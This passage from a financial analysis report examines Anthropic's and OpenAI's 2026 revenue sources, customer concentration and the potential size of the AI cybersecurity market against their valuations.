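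- Reading a net loss as money spent. Oreskovic gives Anthropic's loss for those nine months as $104 billion, and explains that most of it comes from the accounting treatment of notes that convert into shares. Only cash belongs in the formula.
- Combining a price from one day with a value from another. Kitson puts the company at $1.76 trillion with the shares at $91.05 in after-hours trading, but that value fits the day's closing price of $97.17.
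- Judging each company as though the other did not exist. OpenAI might plausibly win a quarter of all spending on AI in 2036, and so might Anthropic, but they are largely competing for the same customers. The success that justifies one price makes the other harder to justify.

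## Finding out where today's revenue comes from

Anthropic reported revenue of $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company put its run rate at the end of October at $81 billion. Both figures are probably right, because they measure different months.

### How the run rate is built

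Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of metered charges by 13 and adding a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). If October's sales mix matched that of the first nine months, when metered use brought in 79% of revenue, the $81 billion run rate comes from about $4.9 billion of metered charges and $1.4 billion of subscription fees (own calculation). Every extra $100 million that customers spend on metered use in those 28 days therefore adds $1.3 billion to the run rate, even if they don't keep spending it.

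The quarterly figure is an average over July, August and September, while the run rate is based on October alone. Because the company is growing so fast, this difference explains most of the gap. The run rate was about $65 billion at the end of July and $71 billion at the end of September. Their average, $68 billion, matches the quarter's revenue in the accounts, scaled up to a year (own calculation).

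The run rate is still less reliable than the quarterly figures, though those are also unaudited. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) says the run rate is based on internal data that no outside party has verified. Anthropic warns that holidays can distort it, that it is not a forecast, and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

The run rate can also include money from customers whom Anthropic later finds to be breaking its rules. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that such customers supplied 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion (own calculation). Some outside experts believe that much of this revenue comes from distillation, which means querying a model an enormous number of times to train another model on the answers. If they are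 right, part of today's demand for the best models comes from people building cheaper substitutes for them.

### Growth since 2023 and the slower third quarter

Anthropic overtook OpenAI during 2026, so its growth figures partly reflect one company catching up with the other. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, avoids this problem by adding the two companies' revenue run rates together. The total tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. By August 2026 it had grown to 3.5 times its level at the start of the year, from $30 billion to $105 billion.

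The same sum was about $131 billion at the end of October. It had grown 25% in roughly three months, compared with an average of about 65% per three months earlier in the year (own calculation). Even the slower pace is far above the 40% to 50% a year that the reference case for the spring valuations requires, but that case requires such growth for ten years. The lowest joint requirement for the spring prices, $733 billion, is 5.6 times the October total.

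Anthropic's revenue figures show when its growth slowed. The first three figures below are company announcements collected by Willison (2026), the fourth is from the press report that You and Bye use, and the last two come from Ehsan. The growth rates are this report's calculations. Two are ranges because Anthropic said only that it passed $47 billion sometime in May.

| Date in 2026 | Run rate | Average monthly growth since the previous figure |
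|---|---|---|
| Start of January | $9 billion | |
| April 6 | $30 billion | 46% |
| May | $47 billion | 30–70% |
| End of July | $65 billion | 11–17% |
| September 30 | $71 billion | 4–5% |
| October 31 | $81 billion | 14% |

Anthropic's accounts show the same pattern. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Percentage growth normally falls as a company gets bigger, but Anthropic also added less revenue in dollars, $5.4 billion in the third quarter compared with $6.8 billion in the second (own calculation).

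Commentators have offered at least half a dozen reasons. Damodaran mentions that OpenAI gained market share, that Anthropic ran short of computing capacity, and that some businesses moved to cheaper open models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the practical quality of Anthropic's models was weaker for a while. People disliked three successive versions of Opus, Fable had problems over the retention of customers' data, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also reports claims that customers use less in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. Anthropic itself says that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

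Of these, only the move to open models directly supports the sceptics' premise that cheaper models will take over the work. Cheap rivals may have forced the price cuts, but the cuts explain little. Without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47% (own calculation), still far below 144%.

The timing suggests that a lot of spending moved between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, to a warm reception, and its run rate rose 70% over the third quarter. Anthropic's rose by only 9% in August and September, but it jumped 14% in October, while OpenAI's was flat for two months. Sacra says that companies often use both suppliers and shift work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. That would fit these figures, although nobody has published the customer-level data that could confirm it. Customers who switch between frontier models evidently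 want a frontier model, but they are not loyal to any particular one, which will make it hard for either company to keep its prices up.

You and Bye suggest a longer-term reading, in which the growth of 2026 may be a single spurt that began when coding agents became useful enough, around the release of Opus 4.5 in late 2025. ChatGPT set off a similar spurt at OpenAI, whose revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 but only threefold in 2024. Whether another spurt follows depends on whether there are more such thresholds, for instance in office work outside software, and we can't tell that from eleven months of growth.

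### Fifty or seventy billion for OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue figures reach the public through leaks and announcements, which have conflicted. On September 29, Mills (2026) put its annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion in *Scoop*. Nine days later, Mills (2026) corrected that to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

The difference comes mostly from an accounting choice. Suppose a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider such as Amazon. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The $70 billion figure came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted a direct comparison.

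Only the $50 billion run rate fits OpenAI's third-quarter revenue under the company's own accounting. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the quarter at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies that OpenAI took in about $10 billion, or $40 billion a year. If OpenAI's run rate rose 70% during the quarter to reach $50 billion in September, it started at about $29 billion, and the midpoint is about $40 billion. If it rose 70% to reach $70 billion, the midpoint would be about $56 billion (own calculations).

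Investors who compare the two companies should therefore adjust one company's revenue figure. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies keep 20% of such sales (an assumption), Anthropic's $81 billion would be about $73 billion by OpenAI's method (own calculation). The choice of method doesn't affect cash. Recording the full $100 gives higher revenue and a lower margin, and the two effects cancel out when someone works back from a price.

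The $70 billion figure reappeared as a forecast on October 9, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its run rate to reach or exceed that amount by the end of the year, mostly through growth in business sales (cited in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*). But OpenAI ended November at $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report (cited in Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). To meet the forecast, the run rate would have to rise 40% in December.

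Insiders mainly blame the flat sales on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. That can explain why growth did not resume but not why it stopped, because sales had already been flat for about six weeks when OpenAI released the model on November 17. Early testers complained that it was close to unusable on complex work, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded on the day of release that the company had a lot to do to make its models easier to work with.

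### How much depends on a few customers

Anthropic reports how many customers spent above certain amounts over the previous twelve months. Each row of the table also counts the customers in the rows below it. The figures for a year earlier come from Ehsan and Damodaran.

| Spending over twelve months | Customers, September 30, 2026 | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| At least $100,000 | more than 11,900 | more than 950 |
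| At least $1 million | more than 1,900 | fewer than 100 |
| At least $10 million | about 250 | |

The 11,900 customers in the top row spent $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers spent the remaining $9.2 billion, or about $230 each (own calculation), close to the price of a year's subscription at $20 a month.

The five largest customers spent far more than the average of $2.2 million. They supplied a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each (own calculation). Their share fell from about 29% in the first half (own calculation) to 21% in the third quarter. In 2025 two customers supplied 12% each, according to 量子位's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), but in the first nine months of 2026 no customer exceeded 10%. Losing one of the top five would now reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 4% on average, which would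 hurt but would not by itself bring the valuation down.

The lack of long contracts is a bigger weakness. Rolfes, in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, describes the revenue as repeatable "but not necessarily contractual". Sacra reports that at the end of September customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future sales, about two months of revenue at October's pace (own calculation). Most of the rest depends on customers choosing to keep buying. Anthropic also depends on the cloud marketplaces, and the three companies that run them sell competing models.

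The figures for large companies suggest the opposite. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and in the third quarter they spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it. That share is still small enough that most of them could spend several times as much with little effect on their budgets, though they may not want to.

OpenAI depends much more on private individuals than Anthropic does. It announced on December 2 that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users. They would bring in $9.6 billion a year at the lowest price of $8 a month, and $24 billion at $20 a month (own calculation). The higher figure is about half of OpenAI's run rate, which fits the expectation in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) that businesses would supply over half of OpenAI's revenue by the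 end of the year. Rolfes puts the business share of Anthropic's revenue at roughly 80%. Advertising, which is not a sale of access, brings OpenAI another $3 billion a year, about 6% of its total.

### Software development or security?

According to premise 3 of the sceptical argument, few uses still need the best model, so the most useful breakdown would be revenue by task, which neither company has published. According to Sacra's detailed account, Anthropic's prospectus splits revenue by how customers pay and how much they spend, but not by what they use the models for. The available evidence is fragmentary and mostly concerns software.

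SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on June 1 that annualised revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, had passed $2.5 billion within a year of its general release, but didn't give the date. Anthropic's total annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in the first five months of 2026, so if Claude Code passed $2.5 billion in that period, its share of the total at the time could have been anything from 5% to 28% (own calculation). That range is too wide to be of much use, and the Claude Code figure is now at least six months old.

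It also misses a large part of the coding market. Many programmers use Claude through tools that other companies sell, and Anthropic counts that as metered use by those companies. Some investors guess that the two big customers of 2025 were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If this unconfirmed guess is right, such tools supplied 24% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, not counting Claude Code. Cursor and Copilot both let users choose models from several suppliers, so this revenue would also be among the easiest to lose.

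Anthropic's growth accelerated in 2026, which You and Bye attribute to coding agents. Sacra describes finance, law, marketing and scientific research as markets Anthropic could expand into beyond software budgets, and finds no commercially significant revenue from science so far.

There is no revenue figure for security. Anthropic's product for finding flaws in customers' code, Claude Security, is still in public beta and open only to enterprise customers. When the news of OpenAI's flat sales came out, a company spokesman pointed to "significant new commercial opportunities in areas like cybersecurity". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, also reports that the company cited its cybersecurity and advertising businesses. OpenAI is under pressure to show growth, so it would have good reason to publish a large security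 figure if it had one. It gave no figure, which suggests that the business is still small.

Software development and security work overlap. A programmer who asks an agent to review code before release is often doing both, and no accounting system will separate them. Even so, if Anthropic's revenue is concentrated in one kind of work today, that work is almost certainly software development. People who describe frontier AI as a niche security product have probably mistaken a much smaller use for the main one.

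Revenue from other office work is harder to estimate, partly because announcements about it sound bigger than they are. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. At the list price of $20 per seat per month, seats for all of them would cost $113 million a year, about 0.14% of Anthropic's run rate (own calculation). Anthropic would earn large sums only from metered use on top of the seats. The long list of Fortune 500 customers doesn't prove that the work is varied either, since a bank or a retailer may be buying Claude mainly for its own programmers.

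### Why usage counts cannot fill the gap

Studies of how people use AI usually sort conversations by topic, and marketplaces rank models by token usage. Neither measures spending, as Vercel's figures for open-weight models showed.

An invented example shows how far apart the measures can be. Suppose a company's customers have 90 short chats with Haiku 5.5 and give 10 coding jobs to an agent running on Opus 5.5. Each chat takes 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and each job takes 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, the figures Rolfes uses. All tokens are billed at list prices (own calculation).

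| | 90 chats on Haiku | 10 coding jobs on Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations | 90% | 10% |
| Share of tokens | 24% | 76% |
| Share of revenue | 1% | 99% |

Counting conversations can make coding look like a minor use even when it brings in nearly all the revenue. Real customers are less extreme, and subscriptions can have the opposite effect. A subscriber pays $20 a month whether they have two chats or two hundred, so a light user brings in a lot of revenue per conversation. Discounts for reused input and for work that can wait also mean that revenue isn't proportional to tokens.

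### Spending on the top-priced models

The same problem is worse for model tiers, because the price differences are so large. If Fable 5.2 handled only 5% of Anthropic's tokens and Haiku 5.5 handled the other 95%, with the same mix of input and output, Fable would still bring in about 81% of the revenue, because its price is 80 times as high (own calculation). Tunguz finds that more than 80% of tokens on OpenRouter go to models well below the frontier, but that doesn't show whether most of the money goes to those models or to frontier models.

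Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published revenue by model. Anthropic recommends Opus rather than Fable for most work, and Mowshowitz attributes the company's weak third quarter to customers' dislike of Opus. If that dislike was enough to slow the whole company while Fable was on general sale, Opus probably brought in a large share of the revenue. But this is one commentator's diagnosis, and the data retention problems, which are unrelated to price, may have held Fable back.

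If the guess about Opus is correct, most customers would be declining the most expensive model, as the sceptics expect. But they would still be choosing an expensive one, which is hard to explain if cheap models are good enough for nearly everything.

### What the companies do not disclose

Four missing figures would do the most to settle how concentrated the revenue is:

- **Revenue by kind of task.** Even a rough split between software, security, other office work and private use would test premise 3 directly.
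- **Revenue by model.** Anthropic bills metered customers at a different rate for each model, so it must know this for most of its sales.
- **The names or industries of the largest customers.** If the top five all sell coding tools, then dependence on a few customers and dependence on one kind of work are largely the same risk.
- **Sales of security products and restricted models.** Without them, any figure for what security brings in today is a guess.

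OpenAI's revenue is harder to assess because the company hasn't published a prospectus. It will have to publish one before it lists its shares, which it is preparing to do in the first half of 2027. Anthropic's experience suggests that the prospectus will settle the argument over total revenue but may not fill any of these four gaps.

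## Estimating what cybersecurity and other high-end uses could pay

Premise 4 is that high-end uses are too small to support the valuations. Neither company publishes revenue by task, so testing this premise requires estimating how much buyers spend on such work, how much of it a model could do, and how much of that money would reach the model's maker. Cybersecurity is the natural place to start because even sceptics accept that it is worth the price of the best model.

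### Why security rewards the best model

A slightly weaker model usually does slightly worse work, which many buyers can accept. But in security, defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, so how good a model they need depends on what the attackers have. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and its owner's model finds 90 of them. The other ten do no harm until someone else finds them, so the scan may be good enough one week and inadequate the next, when attackers get a better model.

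A missed flaw can also cost far more than a scan. In an invented example, the best model adds $40,000 to a company's yearly scanning bill, and a serious breach would cost the company $10 million. The extra spending pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a breach by 0.4 percentage points. Anthropic's launch page for the Mythos programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that the global cost of cybercrime is hard to estimate but might be around $500 billion a year.

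Buyers can also check what they get. An engineer can reproduce a reported flaw to confirm that it is real, while a legal opinion or a business plan is much harder to verify. A customer who tries two models on the same code soon learns whether the more expensive one finds flaws that the cheaper one misses.

But checking helps cheap models too. If a cheap model has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw each time it runs, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of finding it at least once. Haiku 5.5 costs an eightieth as much per token as Fable 5.2, so ten runs of Haiku cost an eighth as much as one equally long run of Fable (own calculation). Real runs are not independent, and a weak model will never find some flaws, however many times it runs. The best model can earn a premium only on those flaws, so the size of the premium depends on how many there are.

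### What Mythos found

In a May update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about fifty partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the project's first weeks. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

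Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Mythos found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as severe as Mythos had rated them.

Repairs went much more slowly. By late May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75 of them. It was still early in the 90 days maintainers usually get to fix a flaw before it is made public, but some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), found the low number of patches "weird" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

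The backlog matters for revenue because a company that already has hundreds of unrepaired flaws gains little from paying to find more. It next needs help with repairs, and a cheaper model may be good enough for that. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning and patching product, used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in the product's first three weeks.

### Prices and revenue

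The price of Mythos fell 68% between April and November (own calculation). In April it cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. According to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), Anthropic priced the model's successor, Mythos 5, at $10 and $50 in June, then cut the price by another 20% in November.

Mythos has cost the same as Fable since June, so Anthropic charges security customers nothing extra for the restricted capabilities. When it made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security in August, it billed scans as ordinary token use with no add-on, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). OpenAI, however, charges two and a half times as much for GPT-6 Cyber as for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two leading sellers therefore disagree about whether security buyers will pay a premium, and neither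 has published sales figures that would show which is right.

The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* credited Anthropic's spring growth partly to Mythos, but gave no separate revenue figure. Mythos probably contributed little directly. Anthropic had promised participants up to $100 million in free usage, which would have been under 1% of its second-quarter revenue even if they had paid for all of it (own calculation). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that more than 200 companies and governments had access by June. If 200 organisations had each spent $10 million a year on the model, the total would have been $2 billion, or about 2.5% of Anthropic's run rate in October (own calculation).

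### Who is allowed to buy

Demand for access was certainly real. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it. In October the company replaced its invitation list with three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| Level | Intended for | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | None by default |
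| Red Team Access | Organisations that test defences by authorised simulated attack | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the first level within two days. Reviews for the second level are taking longer than the planned two weeks because of high demand. Anthropic reviews every application for the third level with the US government.

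The rules on resale probably matter more for revenue than the caps on users. By default, approval covers only an organisation's own security. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service, and it cannot yet sell a product in which customers prompt the model themselves. Most companies buy security from specialist firms, so many will pay for Mythos indirectly, through products whose prices and customer relationships those firms control.

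### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers had found in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

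The owner of a large website would have paid a good deal that week for a model that could check the site's systems immediately, so the case is good evidence that AI-found flaws create urgent demand. It also suggests that a model maker may collect only a small share of the benefit. The audits protected millions of sites, but only the researchers needed to buy tokens, because PHP is open-source software and everyone received the fix free.

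The same problem affects much of the world's most important code, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic has been paying to secure this code rather than earning money from it. It gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits in August.

### Sizing the market

The research firm Gartner expects the world to spend $247.5 billion on information security in 2026 and $372.8 billion in 2030, according to Software Strategies Blog, which analyses Gartner's data. If spending continues to grow at 10.8% a year, it will reach about $690 billion in 2036 (own calculation).

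That total is too small for cybersecurity alone to justify the spring valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if every customer in the world gave the two companies its whole security budget, they would fall short of $733 billion, the lowest joint requirement for those valuations.

A realistic estimate has to exclude spending that a model cannot replace. Software Strategies Blog attributes $93.5 billion of the 2026 total to services, such as consulting and outsourced monitoring, which are mostly labour. The remaining $154 billion pays for software and network equipment. A model might do much of the labour and some of the software's work, but it cannot replace a firewall that physically handles a company's traffic.

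Gartner's "AI-amplified" security category, which covers security products and services with AI built in, gives a rough guide to the replaceable part of security spending. Gartner expects the category to reach $204.5 billion in 2030, about 55% of all security spending. Most of this is existing budget that moves to newer products. It also includes the full price of each product, and the model is only one component.

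The most uncertain step is estimating how much of that price would reach the model's maker. A software company with a gross margin of 80%, a common figure, spends 20% of its revenue on the direct costs of serving customers. If all of that went on model use, the model's maker would receive 20% of the price. It could receive more where a model replaces a consultant's labour, and less where the product needs only a cheap model.

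The table combines these steps for 2036. The percentages are assumptions, and the results are own calculations.

| | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| World security spending | $690 billion | $690 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Part that models could do | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Share that reaches model makers | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Model makers' revenue | $28 billion | $76 billion | $210 billion |

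The generous column assumes security budgets grow 15% a year for a decade. All three results cover every model maker, including Google and the sellers of open-weight models, so $100 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together is optimistic.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced security tools. If 500,000 of them paid, each would have to spend $200,000 a year to produce $100 billion in annual revenue (own calculation). About 11,900 customers currently spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, for all purposes combined.

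### What $100 billion a year would be worth

If the two companies get there anyway, the continuing-value part of Peterson's formula estimates what their cash after year ten would be worth today (own calculation).

| Step | 15% discount rate, 25% margin | 10% discount rate, 40% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in year ten | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Cash in year ten | $25 billion | $40 billion |
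| Cash in year eleven, after 2% growth | $25.5 billion | $40.8 billion |
| Value in year ten of all later cash | $196 billion | $510 billion |
| The same value today | $48 billion | $197 billion |

If security revenue grew along the same path as total revenue in Peterson's model, including the first ten years would bring the value of the whole security business to roughly $65 billion in the first case and $250 billion in the second. The two companies are worth about $3.4 trillion together at December prices, so a security business bigger than all of Anthropic today would justify between 2% and 7% of their combined value (own calculations).

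### Reasons the estimate may be too high

The continuing value is based on security revenue growing forever, but the stock of old flaws may be finite. Some of Mythos's best-known finds were old, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Once companies have cleaned up their old code, they may need much less scanning. If revenue shrank by 10% a year after year ten, the continuing value would fall from $48 billion to $22 billion in the first case and from $197 billion to $69 billion in the second (own calculation).

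I doubt the decline would be so steep. People and agents keep writing new code, and some Glasswing partners already use Mythos to check software before release, which is recurring work. Mozilla's experience also suggests that a better model finds flaws in code that a good model recently examined. So each new generation of models may create a new backlog, at least for a while.

Competition from cheaper models is a more serious threat. Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) argues that testers can reproduce Anthropic's showcase results at low cost with public models such as Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. It advises buyers to treat AI flaw-finding as a "commodity input" and shop around.

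Reproducing a published result is easier than finding an unknown flaw, though, because the tester knows that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. The results from Mozilla also suggest that Mythos Preview has an advantage over other models, as do those from XBOW, a security-testing company that called the model a "significant step up over all existing models" on its benchmark. Anthropic selected and published both sets of results, so they are not neutral evidence either. But even Anthropic says that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, and that Mythos is ahead on the most sophisticated ones. The disagreement is therefore about how many buyers need to find those few extra flaws, and nobody has published a blind comparison on fresh code that would settle it.

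Any lead Mythos had in the spring was unlikely to last. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, a period that has just begun. Buyers will still want the best model as long as attackers keep improving, but they will have several sellers to choose from.

Governments can also stop sales altogether. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had gone on sale only days earlier. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A method of bypassing Fable's safeguards had apparently prompted the order, but the company objected that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's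 advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions at the end of June, and that it had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic's run rate still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion at the end of July, so the company could grow very fast for several weeks without its two best models. That is evidence against the view that its revenue depends on them. But Fable had barely gone on sale before the suspension, so the growth does not show how much Anthropic would lose in another suspension.

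The restrictions may tighten. On November 30, Anthropic published results that AI had discovered about lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) found that the results do not break current US standards. Separately, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about unpublished weaknesses in cryptography. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research (relayed in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*, 2026). The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, did not announce a pause. It said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their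 models from helping to develop new attacks.

A capability like this could be extremely valuable to a few buyers, but the companies may never be free to sell it, or even to release the whole model. Axios reported on November 24 (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. If they do, customers will be able to buy only weaker models, which cheap rivals can match sooner.

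### Reasons it may be too low

More dangerous attackers could push security budgets well above Gartner's forecast. A joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers with AI will find flaws faster than defenders can patch them. A company in that position may stop treating security as a fixed share of its technology budget.

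So far the forecasts have hardly moved. In September 2025, months before Mythos, Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast*, expected security spending of $244 billion in 2026. Gartner's figure a year later was only 1.4% higher (own calculation). Its September 2026 edition raised the growth outlook for only one kind of business product, firewalls, because many installed ones cannot run quantum-resistant encryption. That money will go to equipment makers rather than model makers. Gartner (2025) had already named attackers' use of AI as one driver of its forecast, so adding the whole effect of that use to the forecast would count some of it twice.

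Gartner's latest forecast may be too low, though. It predates the PHP flaws and the lattice results. Gartner also expects 12.7% growth in 2026, or 14.5% without services, while the median growth among 17 listed security companies was 17.3%. Its AI forecast seems low too. Gartner expects generative AI models to bring in $139 billion worldwide in 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic were already selling at a combined pace of about $131 billion a year in October 2026, although Gartner's category may be narrower than the companies' total sales.

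A bigger omission is the salaries of companies' own security staff, because Gartner's categories cover only products and outside services. Suppose those salaries come to $500 billion in 2036. If the generous column's percentages applied to them, model makers would receive another $105 billion, raising the generous estimate from $210 billion to $315 billion (own calculation). That would be a huge business, but it is less than half of $733 billion.

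### Drug discovery, materials, law and finance

Outside security, too, a better answer can be worth far more than the tokens it costs. In drug discovery, one good candidate molecule can earn billions. But most of the money and time spent developing a drug goes into testing it on people, which a model can't do. Materials science is similar, but its research budgets are smaller and its tests take place in laboratories and factories.

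Law has much more money in it. A mistake in a large contract or lawsuit can cost millions, so a client may be willing to pay for the best model. But clients often can't tell which model is better, because a bad clause may cause no trouble for years. They may prefer to pay a lawyer who takes responsibility for the result, and let the lawyer choose the model. A lot of legal work is also routine searching and drafting, for which a cheap model may be enough.

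Finance resembles security because investors compete directly with one another. A slightly better forecast can be extremely profitable, but only while others lack it. When every fund can buy the same model, it no longer gives any of them an advantage. Funds might still have to keep paying for the best model to avoid falling behind, which would benefit its seller even if the funds gained little. Compliance and reporting are a steadier source of demand, since regulators punish mistakes there.

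### Royalties, results-based fees and ownership stakes

Model makers can earn revenue in ways other than selling tokens. If a model discovers a drug, its maker might collect a percentage of the drug's sales as a royalty. Peterson found that in January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief proposed licensing, intellectual-property agreements and payment by outcome for scientific work.

Royalties cost little to collect. With a 20% tax rate, $31 billion of royalties would leave as much cash as $100 billion of access sales at a 25% after-tax margin (own calculation). But a 5% royalty on a drug that sells $10 billion a year brings in $500 million a year, so reaching $31 billion would require about sixty such drugs. New drugs usually take a decade or more to reach patients, so most of the money from discoveries made now would arrive in the late 2030s. At a 15% discount rate, that money is worth less than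 a quarter as much today.

The model maker may not even get a royalty. In a collaboration Peterson describes, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments and an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo carried them out. The partners cut the production cost of one protein system by 40%, and Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work. Neither has said whether OpenAI receives a share. Companies may also develop their own models. The robotics company Figure decided it needed to do so for its robots instead of relying on OpenAI's models, so any profit from them will stay with Figure.

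Companies can keep more of the gains by doing the research themselves. Anthropic bought the biotechnology firm Coefficient Bio and has teams working on enzymes and drugs. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, has its own drug candidates. A company that owns a drug collects all the profit if it succeeds, but also pays for the trials and for the candidates that fail.

Results-based fees suit security well because a customer can verify a flaw before paying for it, but the amounts are modest. At an assumed $10,000 per serious flaw, the first 10,000 that Glasswing's partners found would have brought in $100 million. Earning $100 billion a year at that price would require ten million serious flaws a year (own calculation), and maintainers are already struggling with hundreds.

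The companies are also moving into consulting. OpenAI owns a stake in Thrive Holdings and a majority of the OpenAI Deployment Company. Outside investors in the Deployment Company reportedly receive a guaranteed minimum return before OpenAI gets its share. A minority stake is worth less than its size suggests, because OpenAI can count only its share of the profits, not the other company's revenue.

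Peterson uses Accenture as a benchmark for how much cash such services could generate. Accenture generated $10.9 billion in its 2025 financial year, after buying equipment. His reference case requires about $330 billion a year from OpenAI and $367 billion from Anthropic, which is 30 and 34 times as much. If each company built a business that generated as much cash as Accenture, it would cover about 3% of the cash it needs. On the optimistic assumptions, it would cover 7% to 8% (own calculation).

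### Adding the uses together

The table applies the method used for security to the other uses in 2036. Apart from the $690 billion for security, the spending figures are deliberately large round assumptions. Model makers get 20% of the work a model could do in the middle estimates and 30% in the generous ones. The generous estimate for security also includes the faster budget growth and staff salaries (own calculations).

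| Use | Yearly spending | Part models could do, middle / generous | Revenue, middle | Revenue, generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | $690 billion | 55% / 70% | $76 billion | $315 billion |
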